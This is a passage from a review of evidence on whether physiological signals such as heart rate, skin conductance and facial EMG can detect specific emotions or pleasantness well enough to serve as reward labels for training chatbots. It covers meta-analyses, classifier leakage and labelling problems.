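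The average effect of anger is a d of about 0.5, but the effect varies widely between experiments. A rough calculation from the published variances, assuming that true effects follow a bell curve, puts 95% of them between about −0.4 and 1.5. Roughly one in seven would be negative, meaning that the bodily measure falls during anger. Part of this range reflects differences between measures, such as heart rate and sweating, because the calculation combines them all. Still, the range suggests that the average may poorly predict the result of a new experiment.

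Siegel and colleagues then tested whether known features of the studies could explain the disagreement, including the method of inducing emotion, the length of the baseline, the presence of other people and the rigour of the recording. None of the three groups of features they tested accounted for more than 5% of the variance for any emotion. A few individual features did matter. For example, frightened students showed almost no rise in heart rate or breathing rate, while frightened members of the wider community showed clear rises. The researchers tested many such features, so this difference could be a fluke, but companies that test sensors on students and then sell them to everyone else have reason to be cautious.

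Constructionists expect this variation, but the meta-analysis did not show that differences between situations cause it. Few studies record what a person is preparing to do or how much energy that would take, and Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test this part of their theory directly. Their results are stronger evidence against a uniform bodily pattern than for the constructionist explanation of the variation.

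### Missing studies

Journals are more likely to publish striking results than null results, which is known as publication bias. If ten laboratories measure heart rate during sadness and only the four that find a large change publish, a meta-analysis of the published work will exaggerate the effect. Siegel and colleagues asked more than 100 researchers for unpublished data. They received three usable offers, but none of the datasets met their criteria.

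They therefore estimated the bias statistically. A "funnel plot" shows each result against its precision. Small studies should scatter evenly on both sides of the average, so if one side is sparse, studies may be missing. The "trim and fill" method adds hypothetical results to restore the symmetry and recalculates the average. A separate sensitivity analysis calculates what the true average would be if results near zero were less likely to be published.

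| State | Before and after trim and fill | Before and after assuming severe bias |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.48 → 0.62 | 0.51 → 0.35 |
| Fear | 0.40 → 0.14 | 0.47 → 0.35 |
| Happiness | 0.27 → 0.29 | 0.32 → 0.18 |
| Sadness | 0.25 → 0.27 | 0.30 → 0.14 |
| Disgust | 0.10 → 0.07 | 0.09 → 0.06 |
| Neutral | 0.11 → 0.24 | 0.12 → 0.07 |

The two methods gave different results. The abstract says that correcting for publication bias reduces the effects. The sensitivity analysis did reduce them, but trim and fill raised the average for anger and lowered the average for fear to below the neutral level. Neither method measures the missing studies. In trim and fill, real differences between experiments can look like evidence of missing studies, and the sensitivity analysis shows only what would follow if the bias were severe. The safest conclusion is that the averages for fear, happiness and sadness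 are uncertain and may well be too high.

### A classifier for six categories

Siegel and colleagues tested whether a combination of bodily measures might identify an emotion even if no single measure does. They used 241 cases, each consisting of one study's average changes across several measures. For each of the 15 possible pairs of the five emotions and neutral, they trained a support vector machine, a program that looks for the boundary that best separates two categories. The software combined the 15 results to classify a new case. The researchers trained it on nine-tenths of the cases, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until it had classified every case once.

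The classifier was right in 76 of 241 cases, or 31.5%. A program that always answered "anger" would have scored 31.1%, because 75 of the cases were anger. So although the classifier beat the roughly 16.7% expected from random guessing among six categories, that is weak evidence that it learned anything.

| True category | Cases | Identified correctly | Labelled "anger" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 75 | 46 (61%) | 46 |
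| Sadness | 43 | 14 (33%) | 9 |
| Happiness | 39 | 5 (13%) | 11 |
| Fear | 37 | 4 (11%) | 11 |
| Neutral | 29 | 2 (7%) | 9 |
| Disgust | 18 | 5 (28%) | 3 |

Anger was the best category. The classifier gave that verdict 89 times and was right 46 times, or 51.7%. Youden's index combines the two ways of being right:

J = share of anger cases identified + share of other cases correctly rejected − 1.

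Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. Siegel and colleagues report 0.3, although the counts in their table give 0.61 + 0.74 − 1 = 0.35. A verdict of "anger" was about 2.4 times as likely when the case was anger as when it was not, a likelihood ratio conventionally considered weak evidence.

Overall accuracy slightly understates what the classifier learned. With every category weighted equally, it correctly identified an average of 25% of cases, compared with the 16.7% expected from guessing. The data therefore contain some information about emotions, but far too little to label anyone's feelings. The classifier labeled fear as anger nearly three times as often as it labeled it correctly.

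### Objections and replies

The classifier's failure is less informative because more than half of the numbers it used were estimates. Most studies had recorded only a few bodily measures, so Siegel and colleagues filled the gaps with matrix completion, which companies such as Netflix use to predict how customers would rate films they have not seen. The technique assumes that a few underlying factors account for most of the data. If only a rarely recorded measure distinguished fear from anger, the technique could not recover that measure's missing readings.

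The researchers found the assumption reasonable because two factors accounted for 87% of the variance in the completed data, while random data needed five. They also say that the basic-emotion view predicts a small number of underlying factors. Finding so few is only weak evidence for that view, since a general rise and fall in arousal would also make the measures move together.

Levenson and others argue that laboratory emotions are often too weak to produce the full bodily pattern. Siegel and colleagues reply that their ratings of experimental quality explained little. Lindquist and colleagues point to Lench's results as evidence that laboratory procedures do change how people feel. Neither reply settles the matter, because few studies reported how strongly people felt the emotion, and in the 1983 experiment the researchers could tell negative emotions apart only after discarding weak and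 mixed episodes. But even if the objection is right, it doesn't much help someone training a chatbot, because a chatbot's replies will usually provoke milder feelings than a laboratory experiment designed to frighten or anger people.

Kreibig's subtypes of disgust might have opposite effects on heart rate, so that an average near zero hides two clear responses. If half the studies had found large rises and half large falls, Q would be high in Siegel's analysis. For the 12 results on heart rate in disgust it was only 4.1, well below the 11 expected from chance alone, so the studies consistently found little change. Subtypes could still exist, because a single study may have mixed pictures of injuries with pictures of dirt. Heart rate in sadness did vary from study to study, as Kreibig's distinction would predict.

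A less prominent problem is that Siegel and colleagues never compared two emotions within the same experiment. They compared each emotion with a resting baseline, then compared the averages across laboratories. This gave all the results a common reference point, but it also let differences in equipment, participants and procedures affect the comparison. Stemmler's 15 studies had compared anger and fear more directly, which may be why he found differences and Siegel and colleagues did not. They reply that anger and fear supplied 397 of their 739 effect sizes, which should have been enough to reveal a consistent difference. That many effect sizes would reveal a large difference, but variation between laboratories could still hide a small one.

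The emotion labels were also imperfect. When one laboratory called a task "fear" and another called a similar task "anger", Siegel's team kept both labels, reasoning that small changes to a procedure can produce a different emotion. If some laboratories were wrong about what their participants felt, their mistakes would have made any real pattern harder to detect. Companies that train emotion decoders on several public datasets face the same problem.

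Supporters of distinct patterns also say that researchers measure the wrong things. Kreibig, Levenson and Stemmler suggest that total peripheral resistance, which reflects how tightly the blood vessels constrict, may separate anger from fear. Siegel and colleagues had eight effect sizes for this measure in anger but only one in fear, so they could not test the idea, though they doubt it would rescue the theory. Ordinary wristbands do not measure peripheral resistance in any case.

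Siegel and colleagues analyzed study averages. If every frightened person had the same pattern plus random noise, averaging over dozens of people should have made the pattern easier to find, so its absence is evidence against a universal pattern. But averaging would erase stable patterns that differ from person to person. They accept that repeated recordings of the same person might reveal such patterns, and they recommend looking for them. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether a system could learn to read one particular user.

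Most of the people who produced these syntheses had already taken sides. Barrett, a senior author on the 2018 meta-analysis, developed the theory it favoured. Quigley, the other senior author, had already argued for a constructionist view with Barrett, and both had signed the reply to Lench. Stemmler had argued that emotions with distinct functions ought to have distinct bodily patterns. Such commitments affect whether researchers call a mixture of agreement and disagreement "considerable specificity" or "substantial variation". They matter less for the numbers, which other researchers can recalculate from the published table of effect sizes.

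### Positive emotions

Most of this research concerns unpleasant emotions, but a developer who wants to reward good answers needs to detect pleasant ones. *Autonomic Nervous System Activity During Positive Emotions* (Behnke, Kreibig and colleagues, 2022) combined 686 effect sizes from 120 articles with 6,546 participants. It covered eleven emotions, including joy, pride, gratitude, amusement, sexual desire and two kinds of love. On individual measures, these emotions produced either no increase in autonomic activity or a weak and highly variable one.

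Adam Mickiewicz University, where Behnke works, summarises the result as a similar physiological pattern for all eleven emotions. This finding is harder to attribute to theoretical commitment, because Kreibig, the second author, had earlier found considerable specificity. The researchers still call their conclusions hypotheses for future work, because the studies are scattered and many of the emotions have been studied little. Siegel's medium-sized estimate of 0.50 for skin conductance responses in happiness looks less secure beside this larger body of work, because it came from only 198 people.

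Gratitude or contentment may produce a flat signal, so training that rewarded large bodily responses would tend to favour replies that startle or excite people over replies that quietly help them.

Positive emotions might still be detectable in how quickly the body calms down. According to the "undoing hypothesis", they speed recovery from the sympathetic arousal that accompanies stress and negative emotion. If so, a developer could look for a faster return to baseline after a stressful moment. *The undoing effect of positive emotions* (Behnke, Pietruch and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 72 effect sizes from 16 studies and 1,220 people. In most cases, people recovered no faster during positive emotions than in neutral conditions. The effect appeared in studies that combined several cardiovascular measures into one index. Such an index may detect a real effect too faint for any single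 measure, but with so few studies, the result needs confirmation before anyone uses recovery time as a reward.

### Arousal and named emotions

The meta-analyses found that procedures that induce emotion tend to increase sweating and, except in disgust, heart rate, while neutral procedures have smaller effects. A burst of skin conductance responses is therefore some evidence that a person has reacted to something. Siegel and colleagues left out general pleasantness, facial EMG, and how closely bodily arousal follows felt arousal. The evidence on heart rate variability is too limited to show a reliable change in either direction.

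Nobody has shown that the usual heart, sweat and breathing measures can identify a specific emotion across people and laboratories. Some differ between emotions on average. For example, the heart beats faster in anger than in disgust. But no change in these data was unique to one emotion. Stronger emotions, less common measures or repeated recordings of one person might still reveal distinctive patterns. A company selling a wristband to detect anger in any customer would need evidence that these meta-analyses don't provide.

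## Emotion classifiers and how well they transfer

The meta-analyses mostly examined one bodily measure at a time, but a combination of measures can identify an emotion even when each is nearly useless alone. In *Advancing emotion theory with multivariate pattern classification*, Kragel and LaBar (2014) therefore argued for training software on many measures at once to find bodily markers of specific emotions. The classifier that Siegel and colleagues trained combined measures, but it used study averages, and more than half of the values in its data were estimates. Complete recordings of individual people test the idea more fairly.

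An invented example shows how combining signals could work. Suppose general arousal raises heart rate and sweating by the same amount, which varies with a standard deviation of 2 units. Anger adds 1 unit to heart rate only, fear adds 1 unit to sweating only, and each sensor has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 units. A classifier using heart rate alone would distinguish anger from fear about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Subtracting sweating from heart rate would cancel the shared arousal and raise accuracy to about 92%.

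Researchers can train a classifier to find out whether real emotions differ in this way, but the answer depends heavily on which recordings they hold out for testing.

### From a recording to a score

WESAD, a public dataset that stress researchers often use, contains laboratory recordings of 15 people who read neutral text, watched funny clips, took a stress test and meditated. *Retrieval-Augmented Personalization with Foundation Models for Wearable Stress Detection* (Simon and Chetouani, 2026) divided the wristband recordings into 60-second windows that start 3 seconds apart, producing 11,044 windows of skin conductance, pulse, temperature and movement. Each window was labeled by the phase of the experiment it came from, with 54% labeled baseline, 30% stress and 16% amusement.

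The software then needs a description of each window. Alchieri, Alecci and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model for Electrodermal Activity Data*, compare several. The simplest consists of twelve numbers, or features: the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of the skin conductance signal, of its slow level and of its brief responses. Logistic regression, a basic classifier, turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability:

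P(stress) = σ(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₂x₁₂).

Here x₁ to x₁₂ are the features and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. Training adjusts b and the weights w₁ to w₁₂ to fit the labels. A neural network can instead learn its own features from the 240 raw readings in the window, but it usually needs more data.

Accuracy can make a classifier look better than it is. A program that always answered "baseline" would be right on 54% of these windows. Balanced accuracy averages the share of each category that a program gets right, so this program would score only 33%. F1, another common score, combines precision P (the share of windows assigned to a category that belong to it) and recall R (the share of windows in a category that are assigned to it) as 2PR/(P + R). Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for all the categories.

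### When test data resemble training data

Successive windows of length L that start s seconds apart share (L − s)/L of their readings, which is 95% for 60-second windows that start every 3 seconds. If a developer trains on a random 80% of these windows and tests on the rest, about 96% of the test windows will have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. Because each phase of the experiment lasts minutes, the neighbour nearly always has the same label. A classifier could therefore get an almost perfect score by copying the label of the most similar training window, without learning anything general about stress.

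Researchers call this leakage. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) analysed sensor recordings and found that precision under a random split rose with the overlap between windows. Starting a window every 100 readings instead of every 2 lowered the median precision by 0.256, although some of that drop may have come from having fewer windows to train on.

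Removing the overlap doesn't solve the problem if the same people are in both the training and test sets. *DeepArrhythmia* (2026) gives an extreme example from heart-rhythm diagnosis, in which a neural network detected 90.0% of one type of abnormal beat after a random split, but only 9.7% when all the test patients were new to it. With emotion data, if one person reports stress in most of their recordings and another in very few, software can also recognise the person and guess their usual answer.

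Leakage does not always inflate accuracy much. *fNIRSAtlas* (2026), a benchmark of optical brain recordings, compared shuffled trials with consecutive blocks of trials from the same person. Keeping the blocks together lowered average accuracy only from 59.9% to 58.6%. In an audit of software that detects Parkinson's disease, voice recordings were still informative after the auditors separated the patients properly. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) therefore recommends treating scores from mixed records as upper bounds.

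The right test depends on how a company plans to use the classifier:

| What the test holds back | What a good score supports |
|---|---|
| Random windows | Very little, because near-copies may be in the training set |
| Later sessions from the same people | Use by people who have already supplied labelled data |
| All data from some people | Use by new people with the same equipment and tasks |
| Entire datasets | Use with new people, equipment, tasks and labelling methods |

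### Named emotions in the laboratory

Kragel and Labar (2013) recorded skin conductance and heart, breathing and stomach activity while people experienced fear, anger, sadness and other states. They concluded in *Multivariate pattern classification reveals autonomic and experiential representations of discrete emotions* that autonomic activity represents named emotions. *Multivariate Discrimination of Emotion-Specific Autonomic Nervous System Activity* reports that a classifier identified a specific pattern for every emotion tested except disgust. Combining measures can therefore recover information that averages of single measures miss.

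However, Azari, Westlin and colleagues (2020) report in *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* that the patterns differ from study to study, even when researchers use the same methods and stimuli and recruit from the same population. Each emotion may have several valid markers, or different models may capture one marker in different ways. But if two laboratories' classifiers use different patterns to recognise fear, a company can't assume that either will work on its customers.

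Classifiers also do worse as the list of emotions grows. For *The increasing instance of negative emotion reduce the performance of emotion recognition* (2023), Wang, Zhao and colleagues showed film clips to three groups of 15 people and classified their ECG recordings. The chance levels below assume that each emotion was equally common, and the last column gives the gain over chance as a share of the largest possible gain.

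| Emotions in the session | ECG accuracy | Chance | Progress from chance to perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calmness, fear, happiness | 58.85% | 33.3% | 38% |
| The same plus sadness | 41.42% | 25% | 22% |
| The same plus sadness and anger | 31.47% | 20% | 14% |

Accuracy therefore fell more than the longer list alone would explain. Wang and colleagues also found that calmness, fear and happiness became harder to tell apart in the sessions with more negative clips. But each session had different participants, so some of the decline may reflect differences between the groups.

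A product may perform worse than even the lowest of these figures. The researchers told participants what type of clip was coming and discarded recordings when the intended emotion was absent or weak. Their 60-second windows overlapped by 55 seconds. They tested on separate blocks of data but do not describe testing on people excluded from the training data.

### Patterns that last for seconds

All these methods might miss an emotion that comes and goes within a minute. *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* looked for shorter patterns in 45 healthy older adults, who watched one clip each for awe, sadness, amusement, disgust and nurturant love. The researchers recorded eight bodily measures second by second, averaged the recordings over all participants, and had software group similar seconds without knowing which clip was playing. The software found five states,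 and each clip had its own dominant state:

| Clip | Time in the dominant state, group average recording | Time in that state, typical individual |
|---|---|---|
| Awe | 100% | 43% |
| Sadness | 92% | 30% |
| Amusement | 78% | 45% |
| Disgust | 67% | 28% |
| Nurturant love | 87% | 24% |

A person who divided their time equally among the five states would spend 20% of it in each, so the individual figures are better than chance but much weaker than the group figures. In individuals, the dominant states typically lasted 2.5 to 6 seconds at a time.

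The experiment used only one clip per emotion, so its results can't separate the effect of the emotion from that of the clip. Everyone saw the same scenes at the same moments, so a state could reflect how a particular story unfolded. Adjusting for brightness, contrast and sound did not change the states, but this does not rule out effects of the plot. People who reported a stronger emotion also did not spend more time in its state. During a two-minute rest with only a black X on the screen, participants spent an average of 7.8% of the time in a state like that of the awe clip. A reward based on this state would sometimes credit an assistant for doing nothing.

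### What a successful classifier shows

*Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* (Hoemann, Khan and colleagues, 2020) argues that even when a classifier reliably detects anger, the bodily pattern it finds is a statistical summary and need not exist in nature.

Suppose that anger raises only heart rate in half of all angry episodes and only sweating in the other half, each time by 10 units, and that neither changes when people are calm. A classifier that adds the two changes and labels any total above 5 as anger will always be right. The average pattern of anger is a rise of 5 units in both measures, but no angry episode shows this pattern.

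The classifier works only as long as angry people keep responding in one of those two ways. If customers in a new setting respond to anger by going still, and their heart rate falls by 10 units, the classifier will label them calm. A developer could not predict this error from a high score in the original setting.

Hoemann and colleagues looked for natural groupings in heart and circulation data from daily life, without training software on emotion words. Forty-six people wore heart and movement sensors for eight hours a day on about 14 days. Whenever the time between heartbeats changed sharply without recent movement, a phone app prompted them to rate and name what they were feeling. Software then grouped each person's moments by six measures of the heart and circulation.

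The study found between three and eight groups per person, and the groups did not match the emotion words. On average, each word a person used for a feeling appeared in 44% of that person's groups. The pattern that recurred most often across people occurred with "happy", "calm", "annoyed" and "bored". Ratings of valence differed significantly between groups for only two of the 46 people, and ratings of felt arousal for four, when about two would be expected by chance in each case. The groups were more closely related to posture than to feelings.

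This is strong evidence against a simple match between feelings and these six measures, which did not include sweating. It is weaker evidence against emotional patterns in general, because grouping software finds the largest differences in the data, whatever causes them. For example, it might sort photographs of cats and dogs into indoor and outdoor scenes rather than by animal, even though cats and dogs look different.

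Azari and colleagues returned to the same recordings and trained a neural network for each person to predict which of their three most common emotion words they had chosen. The networks were right 47.1% of the time, significantly better than when the researchers shuffled the training labels, which they did 1,000 times. The heart data therefore contain some information about how people name their feelings. Azari's team, which included Kragel, accepts that real emotion categories could produce this combination of results if the measurements were too noisy or sparse for the grouping software to find them. The training and test moments came from the same person, so the study doesn't show whether a network would work on someone else.

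### Large models and new people

Researchers have tried to make classifiers work better on new people by using more data. Labelled recordings are scarce, so they use contrastive learning to train models on unlabelled ones, which are plentiful. In one common version, the model receives two slightly distorted copies of the same stretch of signal and learns to represent them similarly to each other and differently from other stretches. The developer then trains it on a small labelled dataset.

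Kunc, Kazienko and Saganowski (2026), in *Take it Personally*, pretrained a network on more than two million ten-second windows of smartwatch pulse recordings from the daily lives of 22 people, then tested it on 24 others. It distinguished movement from stillness in the new people with a macro F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. They then trained versions of the network, with and without the pretraining, to detect whether people had just felt an intense emotion. On new people, none of these versions scored above 0.48, and random guessing scored 0.46.

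Training only on the test person's earlier days raised the score on their later days to 0.54, compared with 0.49 for guessing. The improvement was statistically significant, even though this version had much less data. Pretraining on other people's data did not raise the score further.

The test may have been unusually hard. An earlier detector triggered many of the questions to participants when their bodies appeared to show emotion. A "no" to one of these questions meant a false alarm, so some of the "no" cases probably resembled intense emotion more than ordinary moments do. The networks also had only the pulse as input. Still, the success with movement suggests that the emotion results were not simply due to a broken sensor or a useless network.

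Alchieri and colleagues built a larger model for skin conductance, called UME. They assembled 29 public datasets with about 23,000 hours of recordings from 731 people, pretrained UME on 20 of them and tested it on the other nine. The table shows balanced accuracy on people who were not in the labelled training data. "Guessing" is the best of three simple guessing strategies, and "expert features" are 45 measurements that researchers designed for skin conductance.

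| Task | Guessing | Expert features | UME after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress or calm | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| High or low felt arousal (WESAD) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| High or low felt arousal (Amigos) | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Liked or disliked (Amigos) | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Mental effort or relaxation | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

The model usually did better than expert features, but not for stress. The result for liking would interest a developer most, since liking is closest to a preference. But its standard error is 0.12, so it could easily be due to chance. Alchieri and colleagues found that more pretraining data helped, but they suspect that the scores are close to the limit of what can be inferred from skin conductance in these tasks, because methods as different as expert features and large general-purpose models gave similar results.

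A user's past recordings can improve accuracy even without labels. Simon and Chetouani's model gained 3.9 percentage points of accuracy on WESAD by looking up similar moments in the same person's past recordings. *Why Nonlinear Models Matter* (2025), which used wristbands to detect stress, mental effort and exercise, also attributes models' difficulty with new people to differences in how people's bodies respond.

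### New datasets

Results from tests on entirely new datasets are even harder to interpret. In *FEEL*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared 16 kinds of model on 19 datasets of skin conductance and pulse recordings. Models trained on real-life data reached an F1 of up to 0.79 on laboratory data, but no more than 0.49 on other real-life datasets. Models trained on data from semi-realistic settings, such as practice job interviews, reached 0.88 on real-life data.

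Recordings from a different setting are probably not easier to classify than recordings from the same one. Singh and colleagues attribute the low score within the real-life recordings to their variety. The makeup of the test data could be another reason. If a share p of the test cases are positive, a program that always answers "yes" has a precision of p and a recall of 1, so its F1 for that category is 2p/(1 + p), or 0.79 when 65% of the cases are positive. The published figures are also the best results from several models, and choosing the best model after the test makes a method look better than it would in use.

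None of these results show that a wristband can tell fear from anger. Singh and colleagues tested high against low arousal, pleasant against unpleasant valence, and the four combinations of the two. Fear and anger usually both fall under high arousal and unpleasant valence. The results from UME are about stress, arousal, effort and liking, and those of Kunc and colleagues are about whether any intense emotion occurred. A company that advertises "emotion recognition" based on such scores may have tested only for arousal.

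### Where the labels come from

Every score measures agreement with a label, which may not record what the person felt. In WESAD, the label usually comes from the task. The stress phase used the Trier Social Stress Test, in which people give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of evaluators. Speaking changes breathing and heart rhythm, so a classifier could score well by detecting speech. Kunc and colleagues argue more generally that models trained on such labels often learn to recognise the stimulus rather than the experience.

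A classifier's apparent success can depend greatly on the choice of label. Singh and colleagues, who categorize WESAD's labels as stimulus-based, report an F1 of 0.83 for valence from skin conductance alone and 0.98 with the pulse added, both on new people. Alchieri and colleagues, who used participants' own valence ratings from the same dataset, report a score of 0.69 for people whose earlier recordings were in the training data. Their main results omit self-rated valence for new people because no method beat guessing on it. The two teams used different windows and scores, so the gap doesn't precisely measure the effect of the labels. But it fits the idea that the task a person is doing is easier to detect than whether they find it pleasant.

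Stimulus labels have little value for rewarding a chatbot, because the company already knows what the chatbot wrote and wants to know how the user reacted. Self-reports come closer to measuring this, but people may forget what they felt or use a scale differently over time. A classifier trained on self-reports also learns the errors in them.

In some datasets, expert observers label the emotions instead. In Singh's comparison, models trained on expert labels reached 0.76 on self-reported data, while models trained on stimulus labels reached 0.63. But only one of the 19 datasets had expert labels, and it consisted of digital job interviews, so the advantage could come from that dataset's task or equipment. Software trained on observers' judgments would also learn what a person appears to feel, so it might score a polite smile as pleasure.

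### How accurate a label must be

If an assistant changes its behaviour as soon as a sensor detects distress, a detector that is right 70% of the time will mislead it three times in ten. Labels for training a reward model can be less accurate than this, because the developer can average over many of them.

Suppose that version A of an assistant upsets users with 20% of its replies and version B with 10%. A detector is right equally often on upsetting and harmless replies, and its errors are independent. With 70% accuracy, it flags 38% of A's replies and 34% of B's, so a real gap of 10 percentage points shrinks to 4. The developer can make up for this with more replies:

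| Accuracy on single replies | Apparent gap between A and B | Replies needed, compared with perfect labels |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9 points | 1.5 times |
| 90% | 8 points | 2.1 times |
| 70% | 4 points | 11.5 times |
| 60% | 2 points | 49 times |

Even 60% accuracy could be enough for a company with millions of users, as long as the detector makes the same kinds of mistakes on both versions. But suppose version B is also funnier, and laughter raises the detector's false alarm rate on harmless replies from 30% to 40%. The detector will then flag 43% of B's replies and 38% of A's. B will look worse than A even though it is better, and collecting more replies won't correct the error.

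With a detector that is right 70% of the time, a difference of about 4.4 percentage points in false alarm rates is enough to reverse the ranking. With one that is right 90% of the time, it takes a difference of about 8.9 points. Before using the labels, a developer would need to check them against what users say and measure the false alarm rate for each kind of reply.

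## Whether arousal shows pleasure, preference or harm

Training needs only a reward that is higher when things are better for the person, so a sensor that could distinguish good from bad would be enough, even if it couldn't distinguish fear from anger. But a "good" reply could mean one that felt pleasant, one the person would choose over another, or one that left them better off. A bodily signal could track one of these without tracking the others.

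### Skin conductance at both ends of the scale

The psychologists Peter Lang and Margaret Bradley recorded people's responses to photographs ranging from babies and erotic scenes to mutilated bodies. Skin conductance rose with how arousing people found a picture, whether it was pleasant or unpleasant. *Facial and Autonomic Manifestations of the Dimensional Structure of Emotion* (Winton, Putnam and Krauss, 1984) reported a similar result with 25 emotional slides. The researchers also secretly filmed the viewers and had judges rate how intense each facial expression looked. Both the skin responses and the judged intensity were largest for the slides that viewers found most pleasant or most unpleasant.

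A signal that rises with both pleasant and unpleasant material can look like a measure of pleasantness if the test material is mostly one or the other. Suppose that five replies have pleasantness scores of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and that they raise skin conductance by 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2 units. The correlation between pleasantness and skin conductance is zero. Removing the most pleasant reply changes it to −0.63, and removing the most unpleasant one instead changes it to +0.63. A developer who tested the sensor on customer complaints could therefore conclude that it measures displeasure, while the developer of a comedy app could conclude that it measures enjoyment.

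Changes in heartbeat also don't reliably show whether a person feels good or bad. In the daily-life study by Hoemann and colleagues, people's ratings of pleasantness after sharp changes in heartbeat averaged about 10 on a scale from −50 to 50, which is mildly pleasant. When the same cardiac pattern recurred in one person, that person's ratings typically spanned 46 of the scale's 100 points. Even knowing which emotion a person felt would not always show whether it was pleasant. Hoemann and colleagues point out that fear can be pleasant on a roller coaster.

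### Frowning and smiling muscles

Facial electromyography (EMG) is better at distinguishing pleasant from unpleasant feelings. Larsen, Norris and Cacioppo (2003), in *Effects of positive and negative affect on electromyographic activity over zygomaticus major*, recorded the frowning and smiling muscles of 68 women as they looked at pictures, listened to sounds and read words. Pleasant material generally increases activity in the smiling muscle and reduces it in the frowning muscle. Activity in the frowning muscle had the more linear relationship with pleasantness. That muscle also tensed with negative feelings and relaxed with positive ones, while the smiling muscle did not respond in both directions. A single pair of electrodes above the eyebrow can therefore detect both positive and negative feelings.

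Later studies found the same difference between facial and skin signals. In *Exploration of Emotion Dynamics Sensing Using Trapezius EMG and Fingertip Temperature*, people continuously rated their feelings for a set of film clips. Facial EMG correlated with their pleasantness ratings, and skin conductance with their arousal ratings.

The correlations are modest, however. *Relationships among Facial Mimicry, Emotional Experience, and Emotion Recognition* reports figures for people who watched moving facial expressions. Felt pleasantness correlated at −0.26 with the frowning muscle and at 0.28 with the smiling muscle. The two muscles hardly correlated with each other (−0.05), so combining them should help. The share of variance that two measures explain together is

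R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²),

where r₁ and r₂ are their correlations with pleasantness and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. This gives about 14%, compared with 7% or 8% for either muscle alone.

A developer who wants preference labels needs to know how often the sensor would rank two moments in the same order as the person. If readings and ratings follow bell-shaped distributions, the probability is

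½ + arcsin(R) / π,

with the arcsine in radians. For R² = 0.14, R is 0.37 and the probability is 62%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. That could be enough for training if the errors were random and the developer had plenty of data, but many of the errors are not random.

Measuring pleasure from the smiling muscles is one source of bias. *Facial EMG sensing for monitoring affect using a wearable device* found that activity in these muscles rose towards both ends of the pleasantness scale. People may grimace at something disgusting with some of the muscles they use to smile. In the same study, activity in the frowning muscle still had a linear relationship with pleasantness.

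People also smile for each other's benefit. *Unobservable Facial Actions and Emotion*, a review of early research, concluded that facial EMG varies with how social a stimulus is, as well as with its pleasantness and intensity. An assistant with a human face and voice might therefore get more smiles than a text-only assistant for the same joke, even if users enjoyed it equally. Concentration also makes people frown, so a user who works through a difficult but excellent explanation of a tax form may frown more than one who skims a vague answer.

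Movement and mild feelings weaken the signal further. Sato, Murata and colleagues (2021), in *Emotional valence sensing using a wearable facial EMG device*, tested a wearable recorder on people watching films and on people playing a bowling game that required them to swing a controller. Afterwards, the participants watched the films or a video of their game again and rated how they had felt from moment to moment. In a model of how facial activity varied with these ratings, the slopes were:

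| Activity | Frowning muscle | Smiling muscle |
|---|---|---|
| Watching emotional films | −0.17 | 0.15 |
| Playing the bowling game | −0.03 | 0.03 |

The slopes for the game were statistically significant, but only marginally so after the researchers removed outliers. Sato and colleagues suggest that the game produced weaker emotions and subtler changes than the films did. The wearable recorder did nearly as well as a conventional wired one during the films, so the equipment was not the main problem. Most conversations with an assistant are probably closer to a casual game than to a film chosen to make people angry or sad.

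### Faces that react to the words

A chatbot mostly produces text, and text has less effect on the face than pictures do. Blom, Aarts and Semin (2020), in *Perceiving emotions in visual stimuli*, showed 28 students positive and negative words and photographs of happy and angry faces. The students' facial muscles responded differently to the happy and angry faces, but neither of the two muscles measured showed a significant difference between positive and negative words. This is not good evidence that words have no effect, because the study was small, covered only the first second after each word appeared, and produced statistics that supported neither an effect nor the absence of one.

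Other experiments did find an effect. In *Bodily Reactions to Emotional Words Referring to Own versus Other People's Emotions*, positive words relaxed the frowning muscle over four seconds, compared with neutral or negative words, and did so more when they described someone else's feelings than the reader's own. In *Somatic and visceral effects of word valence, arousal and concreteness*, people listening to Italian words frowned more at negative words than at positive ones, but mainly when the words were low in arousal, like "bankrupt", rather than high in arousal, like "suffocate". A harm detector based on frowning might therefore be least informative about the most alarming language.

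Even when readers reliably frown at a text, they may dislike the text itself or be frowning at what it describes. Kloostra, Beulen and colleagues (2026), in *Corrugator activity reflects integrated simulation and multifaceted evaluation when processing affective language*, tried to separate the two. They gave 60 Dutch readers 64 short stories in which a character behaved well or badly and later felt happy or frustrated. The word for frustration is negative whichever character feels it, but readers dislike seeing a good character frustrated and may feel that justice has been done when a bad one is.

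The readers' stated opinions followed this pattern. On a seven-point scale, they rated misfortune as 3.5 points less fair than good fortune for good characters, and 2.9 points fairer for bad characters. But they frowned more at "frustrated" than at "happy" for both kinds of character, although the difference was only half as large for bad characters. The researchers had predicted that frowning would reverse for bad characters.

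So readers' faces partly followed the meaning of the word even when their judgement conflicted with it. Judgement did have some influence. When the story went on to explain why a bad character was happy or frustrated, readers who cared most about people getting what they deserve frowned more at the character's good fortune. That result is exploratory and needs repeating. Readers had rated how good or bad the character's behaviour was earlier in each story, and these ratings correlated with frowning at only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variance.

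People will frown at an accurate summary of an earthquake because the news is bad. Comparing two summaries of the same earthquake would remove much of this effect. If a developer compared a summary of an earthquake with a summary of a wedding, the label would reflect the news rather than how well the assistant summarized it.

### Agreement between bodies and reports

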